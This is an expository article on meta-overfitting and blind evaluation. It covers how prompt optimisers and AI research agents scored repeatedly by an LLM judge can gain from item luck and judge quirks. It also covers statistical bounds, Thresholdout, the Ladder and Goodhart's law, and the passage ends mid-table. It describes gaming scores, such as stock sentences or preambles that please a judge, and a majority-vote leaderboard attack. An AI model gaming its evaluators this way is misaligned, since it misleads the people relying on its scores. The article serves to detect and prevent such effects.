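# Blind evaluation of systems optimised against a judge's scores

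## What happens when an optimiser is scored again and again

Many systems improve by trial and scoring. An optimiser proposes a new version of the system, a judge scores it, and the version with the best score goes into the next round. Search programs, training runs, AI agents that do research, and people who keep adjusting a design to raise its score all work this way. This process keeps whatever raises the score. No scoring is perfect, so after enough rounds part of the rise can come from mistakes in the measurement. In a blind evaluation, someone checks for this by measuring the finished system in a way that the process had no chance to adapt to.

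### A prompt, a judge and 200 rounds

Suppose a program is designed to improve the prompt that tells a language model how to summarise a news article. It starts from a hand-written prompt. In each round it rewrites the prompt, has the model summarise the same 40 articles, and passes the summaries to a second language model, which grades each one from 1 to 10 against a rubric (a written list of what a good summary must do). The program averages the 40 grades, and after 200 rounds it returns the prompt with the highest average. If the hand-written prompt averaged 6.2 and the winner averages 7.6, the 1.4-point difference may overstate how much the summariser has improved, because the program used those same grades to choose the winner.

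Loops like the one in this invented example are in ordinary use. *metaTextGrad* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reduces existing prompt optimisers to four operations: set up, propose a change, update the current best version after scoring the proposal on a validation set, and return the best version found. *Autodata* (2026) describes a loop about the same size as the example. The loop rewrote the prompt of an agent that writes question-and-answer pairs from research papers. The agent's pass rate under a rubric-based judge rose from 62.1% to 79.6% over 233 iterations, of which the loop accepted 126. Judges in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) use the same ten-point scale as the example, returning a whole number from 1 to 10 and one supporting quotation for each quality measured.

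The *optimiser* is whatever proposes new versions of a system and keeps those that score well. Here it is the rewriting program, but it could also be a person, a training run or an AI agent. The *judge* is whatever turns an output into a score. Here it is the grading model with its rubric, but it could also be a test suite, a human panel or a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences). The *scored set* is the 40 articles whose summary grades drive the loop. A *second split* would be another 40 articles from the same newspapers that the team sets aside, with the same judge grading their summaries on the same rubric.

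Items that the optimiser never sees are usually called *held-out*, but their scores may still be fed back to it. *Autodata* re-evaluates each rewritten prompt on "held-out validation papers" and accepts the rewrite only if it scores higher there than its parent prompt, so the scores on those papers guide the search.

A *blind metric* must meet stricter conditions. Roughly, neither the optimiser nor its operators learn anything from it during the search, and its format and scoring errors differ from the judge's. For the summariser, one candidate would be to have readers try to answer factual questions about each article from the summary alone, and hand over their results only after round 200.

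### Fitting the items and fitting the evaluation

In ordinary overfitting, a model fits its training items so closely that it learns their quirks along with their general pattern, and then does worse on new items. The summariser does not overfit in this way, because the weights of both language models do not change during the 200 rounds.

The fitting happens in the choice among versions. Cawley and Talbot (2010) describe machine learning as two nested loops. The inner loop sets a model's parameters to optimise a training criterion, and the outer loop adjusts the hyperparameters (settings that stay fixed while the model trains) to optimise a criterion for selecting models. Ordinary overfitting happens in the inner loop, whereas *meta-overfitting* happens when the outer loop, the only loop in a prompt search, overfits its choice of prompts, methods or versions to the evaluation that guides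 it.

*Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, distinguishes two ways that repeated scoring can inflate the best score. The first is selection. Suppose that all 200 rewrites were equally good, and that each average of 40 grades differed from its true value independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The highest of the 200 averages would then be about 0.7 above the true value, which is half the gain in the example, without any real improvement. The second is adaptation, in which the optimiser uses earlier scores to propose versions that suit this particular set of items better and better.

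To separate the two effects, Schröder and colleagues compared random search, which ignores earlier scores when it proposes a configuration, with Bayesian optimisation, which uses them. They ran each method 100 times on 64 datasets, with 250 iterations per run. They found adaptive overfitting in Bayesian optimisation on 41 of the 48 classification datasets, while the regression datasets were surprisingly resistant to it. On 29 two-class datasets, the configuration Bayesian optimisation finally chose was on average 3.3 percentage points more accurate in validation than on test data. A prompt rewriter that reads its own past results is susceptible to both effects.

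The winner of the 200 rounds may still be the best version even if its true quality is below 7.6. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) therefore uses "meta-overfitting" for the gap between the test error and the validation error of the current best version, and "overtuning" for the more damaging case in which the search replaces an earlier best version with one that does worse on new data. The paper reanalyses the records of several large studies, counting only runs where the search had at some point improved on its starting configuration. About 60% of these runs showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the search ended with a configuration worse than the one it started from. The typical harm is therefore mild, at least where scoring is a comparison with known labels. These figures do not cover the additional error introduced by using a language model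 as judge.

The term "meta-overfitting" has no settled meaning, so a reader has to check which loop it refers to. In meta-learning, where a model trains across many tasks to adapt quickly to a new one, *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) uses it for a growing gap between performance on the training tasks and on the test tasks. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) divides it into a failure to generalise to new tasks and a kind of memorisation in which the shared parameters produce the answers directly and the adaptation step contributes nothing. The vocabularies can also overlap in a single experiment. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) evolves one shared prompt, keeps the candidate that scores best on a group of "meta-validation" users, and calls the whole procedure meta-learning.

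### How scores reach the optimiser

How far an optimiser can adapt to a judge depends partly on the feedback it gets after each round. The most limited feedback is a single number. In the example, the optimiser would get 200 averages over the whole search, with no hint of which articles went well. But Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that even aggregate feedback carries information whenever it repeatedly influences which version to select or when to stop.

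A per-item breakdown gives the optimiser much more information. The rewriting program would receive 8,000 grades instead of 200 averages, and if article 17 kept getting a 4, it could add an instruction that suits that article. Some experimenters deliberately reveal more about one set of items than another. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), a search over harnesses (the code that surrounds a language model and turns it into an agent) has access to the score, the log and the full course of events for every item in the search set, but only to the aggregate score for a separate validation set.

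The judge's written reasons give the optimiser even more information than the scores alone. If the judge explains that a summary left out the number of casualties, the next version of the prompt can ask for casualty figures. GEPA, a widely used method, relies on such explanations. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), it runs a prompt on a sample of examples, gives a second model a plain-language account of what went wrong, has that model write a new prompt, and keeps the new prompt if it scores better. Written reasons help the optimiser fix real faults faster, but they also reveal the judge's tastes, including the mistaken ones.

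A leaderboard lets optimisers learn from each other's scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set five AI agents to work in parallel on training methods that would make a small model behave better. Each agent received an overall score and a breakdown by benchmark, but never saw a test example. Every result also went to a shared forum with a copy of the code, and a leaderboard ranked all the methods, so each agent could build on the best attempt of the other four. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one experiment on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result fits the idea that other agents' scores are useful feedback. For counting how often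 scores have revealed information about a test set, five agents that share a leaderboard are closer to one optimiser than to five.

The last channel is a person who looks at results and decides what to try next. It is easy to overlook because no code implements it. Suppose the summarisation team never connects the second split to the program, but the team leader reads its results every Friday and on Monday tells the program to try shorter prompts. The second split is now part of the loop. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) recalls a similar observation that researchers across a field who copy each other's settings and code are implicitly training on the shared test data, even though none of them ever feeds that data to a model.

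A person can also help counter the problem. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that the authors and an AI agent revised a judge's prompt about 50 times to bring the judge closer to human reviewers. They compared the judge's reasoning with the reviewers' notes and rejected edits that gave the right score for the wrong reason, which a program that receives only scores could not have done.

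### Item luck and scoring quirks

Some of the 1.4 points may be real improvement. If a rewrite includes an instruction to keep every "not" and every figure from the source, readers benefit and the grades should rise. A loop can also pick up two things that don't help readers, and these differ from each other in how they behave on new articles.

*Item luck* is the part of a gain that comes from chance features of the items scored. If 15 of the 40 articles happen to be football reports, where the result of the match is most of the news, a version that opens every summary with a number will do well on those 15. In a fresh batch with three football reports and a lot of politics, the advantage disappears.

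The results in *metaTextGrad* match the pattern that item luck would produce. Averaged over four benchmarks, all four prompting methods that did not search over prompts scored slightly higher on test items than on validation items, while all five optimisers scored slightly lower. The strongest optimiser scored 0.56 on validation items and 0.53 on test items, compared with 0.40 and 0.41 for the plainest prompt, so it kept most of its gain. Each benchmark had only 40 to 100 test items, so any single gap of this size between validation and test scores is weak evidence.

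*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi's field report (2026) on prompt optimisation in production, describes a larger drop. The system being optimised was itself a judge of code quality. After tuning on a small subset of code directories, it matched the human scores exactly in 80% of cases, but the rate fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54 directories. Some of that fall may have another cause, since a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

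Luck can also come from the run rather than the items. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that the same judge prompt's score on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, could differ by about 0.13 from one run to the next. The total gain from 50 revisions was 0.18, from 0.37 to 0.55. Scoring the winner several more times corrects for luck in the run, but not for luck in the items, because the football reports are still among them.

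A *scoring quirk* is a systematic error of the judge or the format that raises scores without raising quality. For example, a grading model might tend to give an extra point to any summary that ends with "This covers all the main points of the article." Eventually a rewrite adds an instruction to include such a sentence, the average score rises, and the loop keeps the instruction. The sentence tells readers nothing, but it continues to raise scores on each new set of 40 articles.

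Wahi documents a closely related case, in which a judge checked whether an agent's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser revised the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. These are single runs from one author's own systems, but repeating a run there typically changed the result by at most one case, far less than the 57-point rise.

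An optimiser can exploit quirks in the test items rather than in the judge. *Harness-Delta Attribution* describes a controller for ALFWorld, a collection of simulated household games. The controller makes no calls to a language model and relies on built-in tables of object locations and task steps. It won 93.3% of held-out games because every split shares the same simulator, objects and rules.

Testing on fresh items with the same judge can therefore expose a version that fits particular articles but still miss a shortcut that works on all of them, as Wahi also argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The team's 7.6 combines real improvement, luck with the items and scoring quirks. The team still has to find an evaluation that can distinguish real improvement from the other two.

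## How far a fixed test set can be reused: the statistical theory

How much of a reported gain is due to luck in the choice of items depends on how many items the judge scores and how many versions compete. It depends even more on whether the optimiser receives earlier scores before proposing the next version. The mathematical bounds with and without access to earlier scores differ greatly.

### Versions fixed in advance

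Suppose someone draws n items independently from a large population, and a judge gives each output a score between 0 and 1. A version's measured score is its average over the n items, and its true score is the average it would get over the whole population. For one version written before anyone looked at the items, the probability that these two scores differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n), by Hoeffding's inequality.

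With k versions, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, or 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take this as their starting point. Setting the expression equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ),

which is of order √(log k / n). With 1,000 items and a failure probability of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for a single version, 7.0 points for 400 versions and 9.4 points for a million. The number of versions matters little because it enters only through its logarithm. To halve the margin, however, the tester needs four times as many items.

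No method of estimating the scores would improve the order of this bound. *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (Elder, 2017) illustrates the reason with coins. Each coin is slightly biased towards heads or tails, and someone has to judge the direction of each bias from n flips. The more coins there are, the more likely at least one of them is to give a misleading run of flips. Blum and Hardt prove a matching lower bound for leaderboards, which holds even when competitors fix all their entries in advance.

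### The best of 150 equal versions

An optimiser usually reports only its best-scoring version, and this alone inflates the score. If an optimiser scores 150 versions on 200 items each, and every version has a true accuracy of 70%, the standard deviation of each measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The highest of 150 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring version would therefore score nearly 79% on average, 8 to 9 points above its true accuracy.

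With 1,500 versions, the inflation would be about 11 points. With the original number of versions but 800 items instead of 200, it would be a little over 4. These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. Real variants of one system tend to fail on many of the same items, so their scores vary together and the highest score is inflated less.

This selection effect is within the bound for fixed versions, which allows almost 15 points here, and it is easy to correct. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that standard methods can account for it when the set of versions is known and does not depend on the test data. Scoring the winner once on fresh items also works, because the winner's luck on the original items does not carry over.

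### When each version depends on earlier scores

The derivation above holds only if every version is independent of the items. In an optimisation loop, only the first version meets that condition, because the optimiser writes each later one after seeing scores that depend on the items. The sum of probabilities must therefore include every version the optimiser would have submitted had the scores come out differently, as well as the k versions it did submit.

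Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the systematic study of this problem, now called adaptive data analysis, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). In their analysis, the number of items needed to answer m questions about a population to a given accuracy grows with log m if the questions are fixed in advance. If the questions depend on earlier answers and the answers are plain averages over the test set, the number can grow in proportion to m.

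The standard demonstration uses a test of 1,000 items whose labels are coin flips, so every possible answer sheet has a true accuracy of 50%. An optimiser with no access to the labels submits 400 random answer sheets and receives the accuracy of each. If a sheet scores below half, the optimiser reverses all its answers, which lifts the score above half. It then makes a final sheet by taking the majority answer of the 400 sheets on each item. In Blum and Hardt's account of this attack, the optimiser discards the low-scoring sheets, while the code in Hardt (2017), *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reverses them.

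The last sheet scores about 69%. The accuracy of a random sheet has a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.58 points. The average distance from the mean is 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.26 points, so after the reversals an average sheet is right on 51.26% of the items. On any one item, the number of correct votes among the 400 then has a mean of 205 and a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right if more than 200 votes are correct. That threshold is half a standard deviation below the mean, and about 69% of a bell curve lies above that point. If the 400 sheets also covered 1,000 further coin-flip items that nobody scored, the same majority vote would be right on about half of them.

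By comparison, the best single sheet of the 400 would score only about 55%. The other 14 points come from combining many hints, each too small to notice. Only the last submission depended on earlier scores, so one adaptive step is enough to exceed the bound for fixed versions.

When k is well below n, the false gain in this demonstration is about a third of √(k/n). Hardt proves that the false gain is of order √(k/n) for any test that reports scores close to the exact averages. To keep the error constant, the tester must therefore add items in proportion to the number of submissions. As Elder notes, this is no better than using a fresh batch of items for each submission.

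Rounding the scores does little to help. Blum and Hardt show that the attack works as long as each reported score is within about 1/√n of the exact one, where n is the number of test items. For 1,000 items that is about 3 percentage points, so reporting whole percentages would not stop it.

The same thing can happen to an analyst who doesn't intend an attack. In an experiment from the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, the data had 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the label. A simulated analyst split the data into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 items each. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation in the holdout set had the same sign and was large enough, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on fresh data, because the analyst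 had used the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to measure the result.

### Counting the bits that come back

What the optimiser can do with the scores depends on how many different things they can tell it. Suppose that all the feedback over a whole search fits into b bits. There are then at most 2^b possible histories, and a deterministic optimiser can end with at most 2^b different final versions. (If it makes random choices, the argument applies to each possible set of choices.) Each of these versions is fixed once its history is fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, and adding up the probabilities works as before with 2^b in place of k. Dwork and colleagues prove a general form of this argument. For averages of scores it gives

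ε = √( (b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ),

which is of order √(b/n).

The majority vote fits this pattern. It uses one bit from each random sheet, namely whether the sheet scored above or below half. The comparison below is for 1,000 items and a failure probability of 5%.

| Random sheets submitted | Margin if all versions are fixed in advance | False gain of the majority vote | Margin after one bit per sheet |
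|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 10 points | 19 points |
| 400 | 7.0 points | 19 points | 37 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 29 points | 59 points |

The attack reaches about half of what the bits bound permits, so the bound has the right order even in this simple case.

The bound also applies when a person occasionally looks at a test's results. Suppose the summarisation team's second split contained 1,000 articles, and the team leader used its results for one yes-or-no decision a week over ten weeks. Those ten bits would widen the margin for the final version from 4.3% of the scoring range to 7.3%. Written feedback can widen it much more, because a hundred-word critique can carry several hundred bits. After a few such critiques, the bound no longer guarantees anything useful for a test of this size. This is a worst case, and the optimiser may still have learned little about the particular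 items.

Feedback that is nearly always the same reveals less about the test set than its length suggests. A loop that accepts or rejects a proposal in each of 200 rounds returns 200 bits if both outcomes are equally likely. If it accepts at most ten proposals, there are far fewer possible sequences of decisions, and 55 bits are enough to record the one that occurred. The loop in *Autodata* accepted 126 of its 233 proposals, so its record of decisions can hardly be shortened.

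### Thresholdout

The first remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose in the 2015 paper, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely but can only send questions to the holdout set, such as "How accurate is this classifier?" For each question, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
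2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the analyst has overfitted the training set. The algorithm returns the holdout answer with noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that replacing any single item in the holdout set barely changes the probability of any answer. Researchers first defined this property to protect people's records. It also limits overfitting, because a version can exploit chance features of the holdout set only if it depends on the particular items in it. If no answer depends much on any one item, then nothing the analyst builds from the answers does either.

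Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer it gives before the analyst has overfitted B times is within a chosen tolerance of the truth. This holds even if the number of questions is exponential in n, provided that B grows more slowly than n². In the experiment with 10,000 meaningless attributes, Thresholdout removed the false gain, and its reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

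For 400 questions, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires more than six million holdout items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say their settings are not meant for direct use, and they set the noise and the threshold by hand in their own experiment. The theorem is more useful as evidence that noisy, sparing answers work in principle than as a guide to the size of a test set.

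### The Ladder

A competition needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far, and Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for that smaller task. The organiser chooses a step size η, say 2 points. The Ladder compares each new entry's score with the best score it has released. If the new score is higher by more than η, the Ladder releases it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the competitor learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement.

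The proof bounds the number of bits needed to record the history of releases. Scores cannot exceed 1 and each release raises the best score by roughly η or more, so there can be at most about 1/η releases. Listing the rounds in which a release occurred and the score released in each takes about (1/η)·log(k/η) bits for k entries. A larger η means fewer bits but a coarser score. Balancing the two gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the competitors choose their entries. The error depends on k only through a logarithm, as it did for versions fixed in advance, but it falls more slowly as n grows, with the cube root of n instead of the square root.

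These constants are also discouraging, since with 4,000 items and 400 entries the theorem still permits an error of more than 20 points. In simulations with 4,000 coin-flip labels, though, the Ladder did far better than this bound against the majority-vote attack, with an error no larger than chance would produce among k random entries. Blum and Hardt used a variant that replaces the fixed step η with one set from the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the current best on the same items. When they reran 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating competition through this variant, the ranking hardly changed. The protection therefore did competitors little harm, although the competition had shown little overfitting to begin with.

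Hardt later found a weakness in the Ladder. Random guesses soon stop beating the best score, so the majority-vote attack gets little feedback. But a competitor who already knows the answers to some easy items can get them wrong at first and correct them a few at a time, so that new guesses keep registering as improvements. Hardt's Shaky Ladder counters this by adding noise to both the comparison and the released score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its error falls as n^(−0.4), whereas no method that releases nearly exact scores can do better than about n^(−1/3). In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n neutralised most of the attack.

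Blum and Hardt suggest that people sometimes naturally behave like the Ladder. An analyst who only checks whether the latest version scores well above the previous best gets few bits of information from the test. This may be one reason heavy reuse of a test does not always lead to heavy overfitting.

### Releasing only pass or fail

A still simpler scheme suits a researcher who needs only a few confirmed findings. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes that the holder of the test data reveal only whether a hypothesis passes a criterion set beforehand, not by how much. If the researcher stops after a few passes, nearly every answer is "fail", so the history of answers can be described briefly. The number of false hypotheses the test can reject may then be exponential in n, but Thresholdout uses up its budget on hypotheses that overfit and can handle only about n² of them.

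Nakkiran and Błasiok acknowledge that the technique is not new. Dwork and colleagues had already described a similar one, SparseValidate, which spends its budget on failures instead of passes. The difference matters in a search because most proposals fail. A researcher can keep another small set of items to measure how good the confirmed version is. However, the technique gives an optimiser very little feedback, so the optimiser needs a separate scored set for routine use.

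### How many adaptive questions anyone can answer

In the 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can answer about n² adaptive questions by adding independent noise to each answer, compared with about n if it returns plain averages. A second method does better when the questions come in a limited number of rounds, with all the questions in a round fixed before any of that round's answers arrive. The number of items it needs grows with the number of rounds times log m. An optimiser that submits 50 proposals together therefore needs a smaller test set than one that submits them one at a time and revises after each score.

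The figure of n² is also close to the limit for efficient algorithms. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Hardt and Ullman, and separately Steinke and Ullman, proved that no efficient algorithm can stay even roughly accurate on many more than n² adaptive questions. In Elder's outline of their attack, the questioner asks questions that the algorithm can answer accurately only by using the particular items it holds, and gradually works out from the answers which items those are. The questioner then asks a last question on which those items are unrepresentative of the population. With unlimited computing time, a method from Dwork and colleagues can handle nearly exponentially many questions. Its running time grows with the number of possible data points, so it is impractical for data with many attributes.

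Elder doubts that this limit is very relevant to ordinary research. In the proofs, the questioner knows the true distribution of the data, but the answering algorithm does not. Someone who knew the distribution would have no reason to run a search or enter a competition, so Elder studies a version of the problem in which both sides start with the same public beliefs. The old attacks no longer apply there, but he constructs a problem on which a broad family of methods, including counterparts of all the earlier proposals, stays accurate for only about n⁴ questions, up to a logarithmic factor. That is far more than n² but far short of exponential.

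The objection seems partly right. A program that rewrites prompts is not given the distribution of news articles and is not designed to reconstruct the test set. But the experiment with 10,000 attributes shows that a sensible-looking procedure can produce a large false gain without that information. The hardness results are best read as limits on what a tester can promise against every possible optimiser, and the typical optimiser will do less harm.

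### Optimisers that see only comparisons

The bits bound also applies to an optimiser if the information it receives is restricted. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *Tuning without Peeking*, using BBoxER, a method they first released in 2025. In each round, the optimiser proposes a small change to a trained model's weights, and the resulting model is compared with earlier ones on the whole dataset. The optimiser receives only the outcome of the comparison, usually one of two or three possibilities, and no scores or gradients. The final model therefore depends on the data only through these outcomes.

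For comparisons with two outcomes, the method can make at most (2nε² + ln δ)/ln 2 − 1 comparisons. If the measured score must be within 5 points of the true one (ε = 0.05) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a test set of n = 10,000 items allows 66 comparisons and one of 100,000 items allows 716. The limit grows linearly with the number of items and does not depend on how many weights the method changes, whereas most classical bounds become useless for models with billions of weights. The limit does not prevent learning, since Labiad and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematics problems within a few hundred evaluations.

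They also show that splitting a search into separate runs allows more comparisons within the same budget. Ten runs of 60 comparisons each have at most 10 × 2^60 possible final versions between them, equivalent to about 63 bits, although they make 600 comparisons in total. This bound requires the runs to stay separate, so it would not apply to the five agents that Chen and colleagues connected through a forum and a leaderboard, because each could react to the others' scores.

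### What the bounds leave out

All these theorems compare the same two quantities, a version's average score on the test items and its average score over the population those items came from. Both averages use the same scoring rule. When the rule is a comparison with correct labels, the population average is the accuracy that people care about. When the rule is a judge's opinion, the gap between the measured score and real quality has two parts:

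measured score − quality = (measured score − population average of the judge's scores) + (population average of the judge's scores − quality).

The first part is item luck. It shrinks as n grows, and Thresholdout, the Ladder and the bits bound all limit it. The second part is the judge's average error on that version, which doesn't depend on n. The proofs don't require this error to be small or to be the same for every version. Treating the population average as a measure of quality therefore requires the further assumption that the judge is correct on average over the population of items. An optimiser can make that assumption false by finding a quirk in the judge's scoring.

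In the summariser example, the stock closing sentence would earn its extra point on every article in the population. The Ladder would release the higher score, and its guarantee would still hold, because the improvement is real by the theorem's definition.

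## Why a second split of the same format is not enough

A second split would remove the part of the summarisation team's reported gain that came from luck with the items, but not the part that came from the scoring quirk. A simple model of selection shows roughly how large the remaining error can be.

### Three parts of a score

Luck and quirks together make up the gap between a measured score and real quality, so a version's score is the sum of three parts:

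score = quality + scoring quirk + item luck.

The quirk here is the judge's average error on that version over the whole population of items. An error that is the same for every version does not affect the choice among them. As Wahi points out, a judge that adds a constant to every true score still ranks outputs correctly. The choice is affected by how much each part varies from one version to the next.

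Suppose an optimiser scores a pool of versions once and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the three parts vary independently across the pool and that each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution). The best prediction of one such quantity from another is then a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The winner's gain is its score minus the pool average. If another evaluation measures the same versions on the same scale, it will on average show this share of the gain:

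share = cov(other evaluation, score) / var(score).

A second split has the same quality and the same quirks as the scored set but new luck, so the covariance is var(quality) + var(quirk). A metric whose errors are unrelated to the judge's has only quality in common with the score. The share it shows is therefore the real share of the gain:

real share = var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(quirk) + var(luck)).

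If the metric's quirks partly overlap with the judge's, the covariance between the two sets of quirks is added to the numerator.

For example, suppose quality and quirks each have a variance of 1, luck has a variance of 0.25, and the pool contains 200 versions. The total variance is 2.25, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest of 200 draws is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.12 points above the average version.

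| Evaluation of the winner | Calculation | Expected gain | Share of the original gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored set | 2.25 / 2.25 | 4.12 | 100% |
| Second split, same judge | (1 + 1) / 2.25 | 3.66 | 89% |
| New metric, quirks of equal variance that correlate 0.5 with the judge's | (1 + 0.5) / 2.25 | 2.75 | 67% |
| New metric, independent errors | 1 / 2.25 | 1.83 | 44% |

More than half of the gain is false, but after the second split the team would probably conclude that about a ninth of it was luck and the rest was real. The *retention* of a gain is the gain on a blind metric divided by the gain on the scored set, with both on a common scale. Here retention is 44% if the blind metric's errors are independent of the judge's, but 67% if they are half shared, so a metric that is only partly different from the judge still overstates the winning system's gain.

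Adding items makes the two splits agree better but only slightly increases the share of the gain that is real. With four times as many items in the scored set, the variance due to luck falls to about 0.06. The second split would then show 97% of the gain, but the real share would rise only from 44% to 48%.

These percentages depend on the assumptions, and the least realistic is probably that quality and quirks are independent. A judge might favour long summaries that readers like less. Suppose the variance of quality is again 1 and that of luck 0.25, but quirks have a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with quality. The total variance is still 2.25 and the second split still shows 89% of the gain, but the winner's quality is now below the pool average by 22% of the apparent gain. The judge's scores on the two splits have exactly the same distribution in both examples, so the team could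 not tell from those scores which situation it was in.

### Goodhart's law and its regressional form

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people act on it. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, first published in 1975), the economist Charles Goodhart examined Britain's troubled experience with the monetary policy approach it had adopted in 1971. He concluded that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

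*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads like a copy of Goodhart's own recollections, reports that central banks tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had so far had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. The relationships that broke down most severely were those of the chosen targets. Picking the most stable past record is selection on a noisy measure, so some of the breakdown could have come from selection alone, even if nobody had changed their behaviour in response to the targets.

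In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this effect of selection *regressional Goodhart*. Selecting on an imperfect measure selects for both the goal and the difference between the measure and the goal. In their simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so a version with a very high measured value probably has both a high true value and a lot of favourable noise. They consider this the most fundamental form of the law because no inexact measure can avoid it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the expected true value in this model. Their formula gives the same real share as the one above but combines quirks and luck into a single noise term.

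*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to naming this effect after Goodhart, because his law suggests something going unexpectedly wrong, whereas the regressional form is only the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation. The objection to the name seems fair, but in the example this error accounts for 56% of the reported gain.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as apparently the easiest to beat, since a Bayesian can discount a high score by the right amount. However, the right amount is hard to know. The team can compare many versions' scores on two splits to estimate the variance of luck and the combined variance of quality and quirks. It cannot separate quality from quirks without an evaluation that makes different errors. In the example, it could correct the gain from 100% to 89%, but would have no basis for correcting it further to 44%.

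### When the optimiser searches for quirks

The model describes a single choice from a pool that the optimiser did not shape. In a loop, each new version builds on earlier winners, and the balance between quality and quirks can change from round to round. Once a prompt is fairly good, real improvements may become scarce, while a judge with many quirks can still be exploited. If the variance of quality among new proposals fell to 0.1 and the other variances stayed the same, only 7% of the next gain would be real, but a second split would still show 81% of that gain.

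Wahi notes that a one-line instruction can alter a model's behaviour substantially, and that an optimiser may need to change a system only slightly to exploit an error close to the starting point. Unlike a misleading answer in a single conversation, a quirk that enters a shared prompt affects every later answer.

Bell curves also leave out rare but very large scoring errors. Suppose one version in a thousand triggers a fault in the judge that adds 10 points, and the rest of the example stays the same. With 200 versions, the optimiser usually finds no such version, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.5 points above average. With 10,000 versions, it almost certainly finds several and keeps the highest-scoring one. The winner's expected quality is then only about 1.0 point above average, because the optimiser has in effect chosen among about ten versions. A second split would not reveal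 that more searching made the result worse, because the fault adds 10 points there too.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how often the measure differs from the goal by an extreme amount. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. However, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that earlier formal work found that whether the law holds depends on how common extreme errors are relative to extreme values of the goal.

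With independent bell curves, a higher score always means higher expected quality, though the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. Gao and colleagues observed true reward rise and then fall as they optimised against a learned judge, so the regressional form alone could not explain their results. They attribute the fall mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation moves outputs outside the range where the judge's scores were a good guide. For example, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to interpolating within known data and the extremal form to extrapolating beyond it. A second split from the same source doesn't help with extrapolation, because the judge makes the same mistake about an extremely long answer whichever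 article it summarises.

### What two splits have in common

How many quirks persist on a second split depends on what that split shares with the scored set. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) documents this in unusual detail for a benchmark that tests language models as the decision-making software of ticket kiosks. Of the benchmark's 955 cases, drawn from six metro systems, Hendriks reserved 717 for generating training data and held out 238 for evaluation.

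| What the splits can share | What a version can exploit | What they share in MetroLLM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
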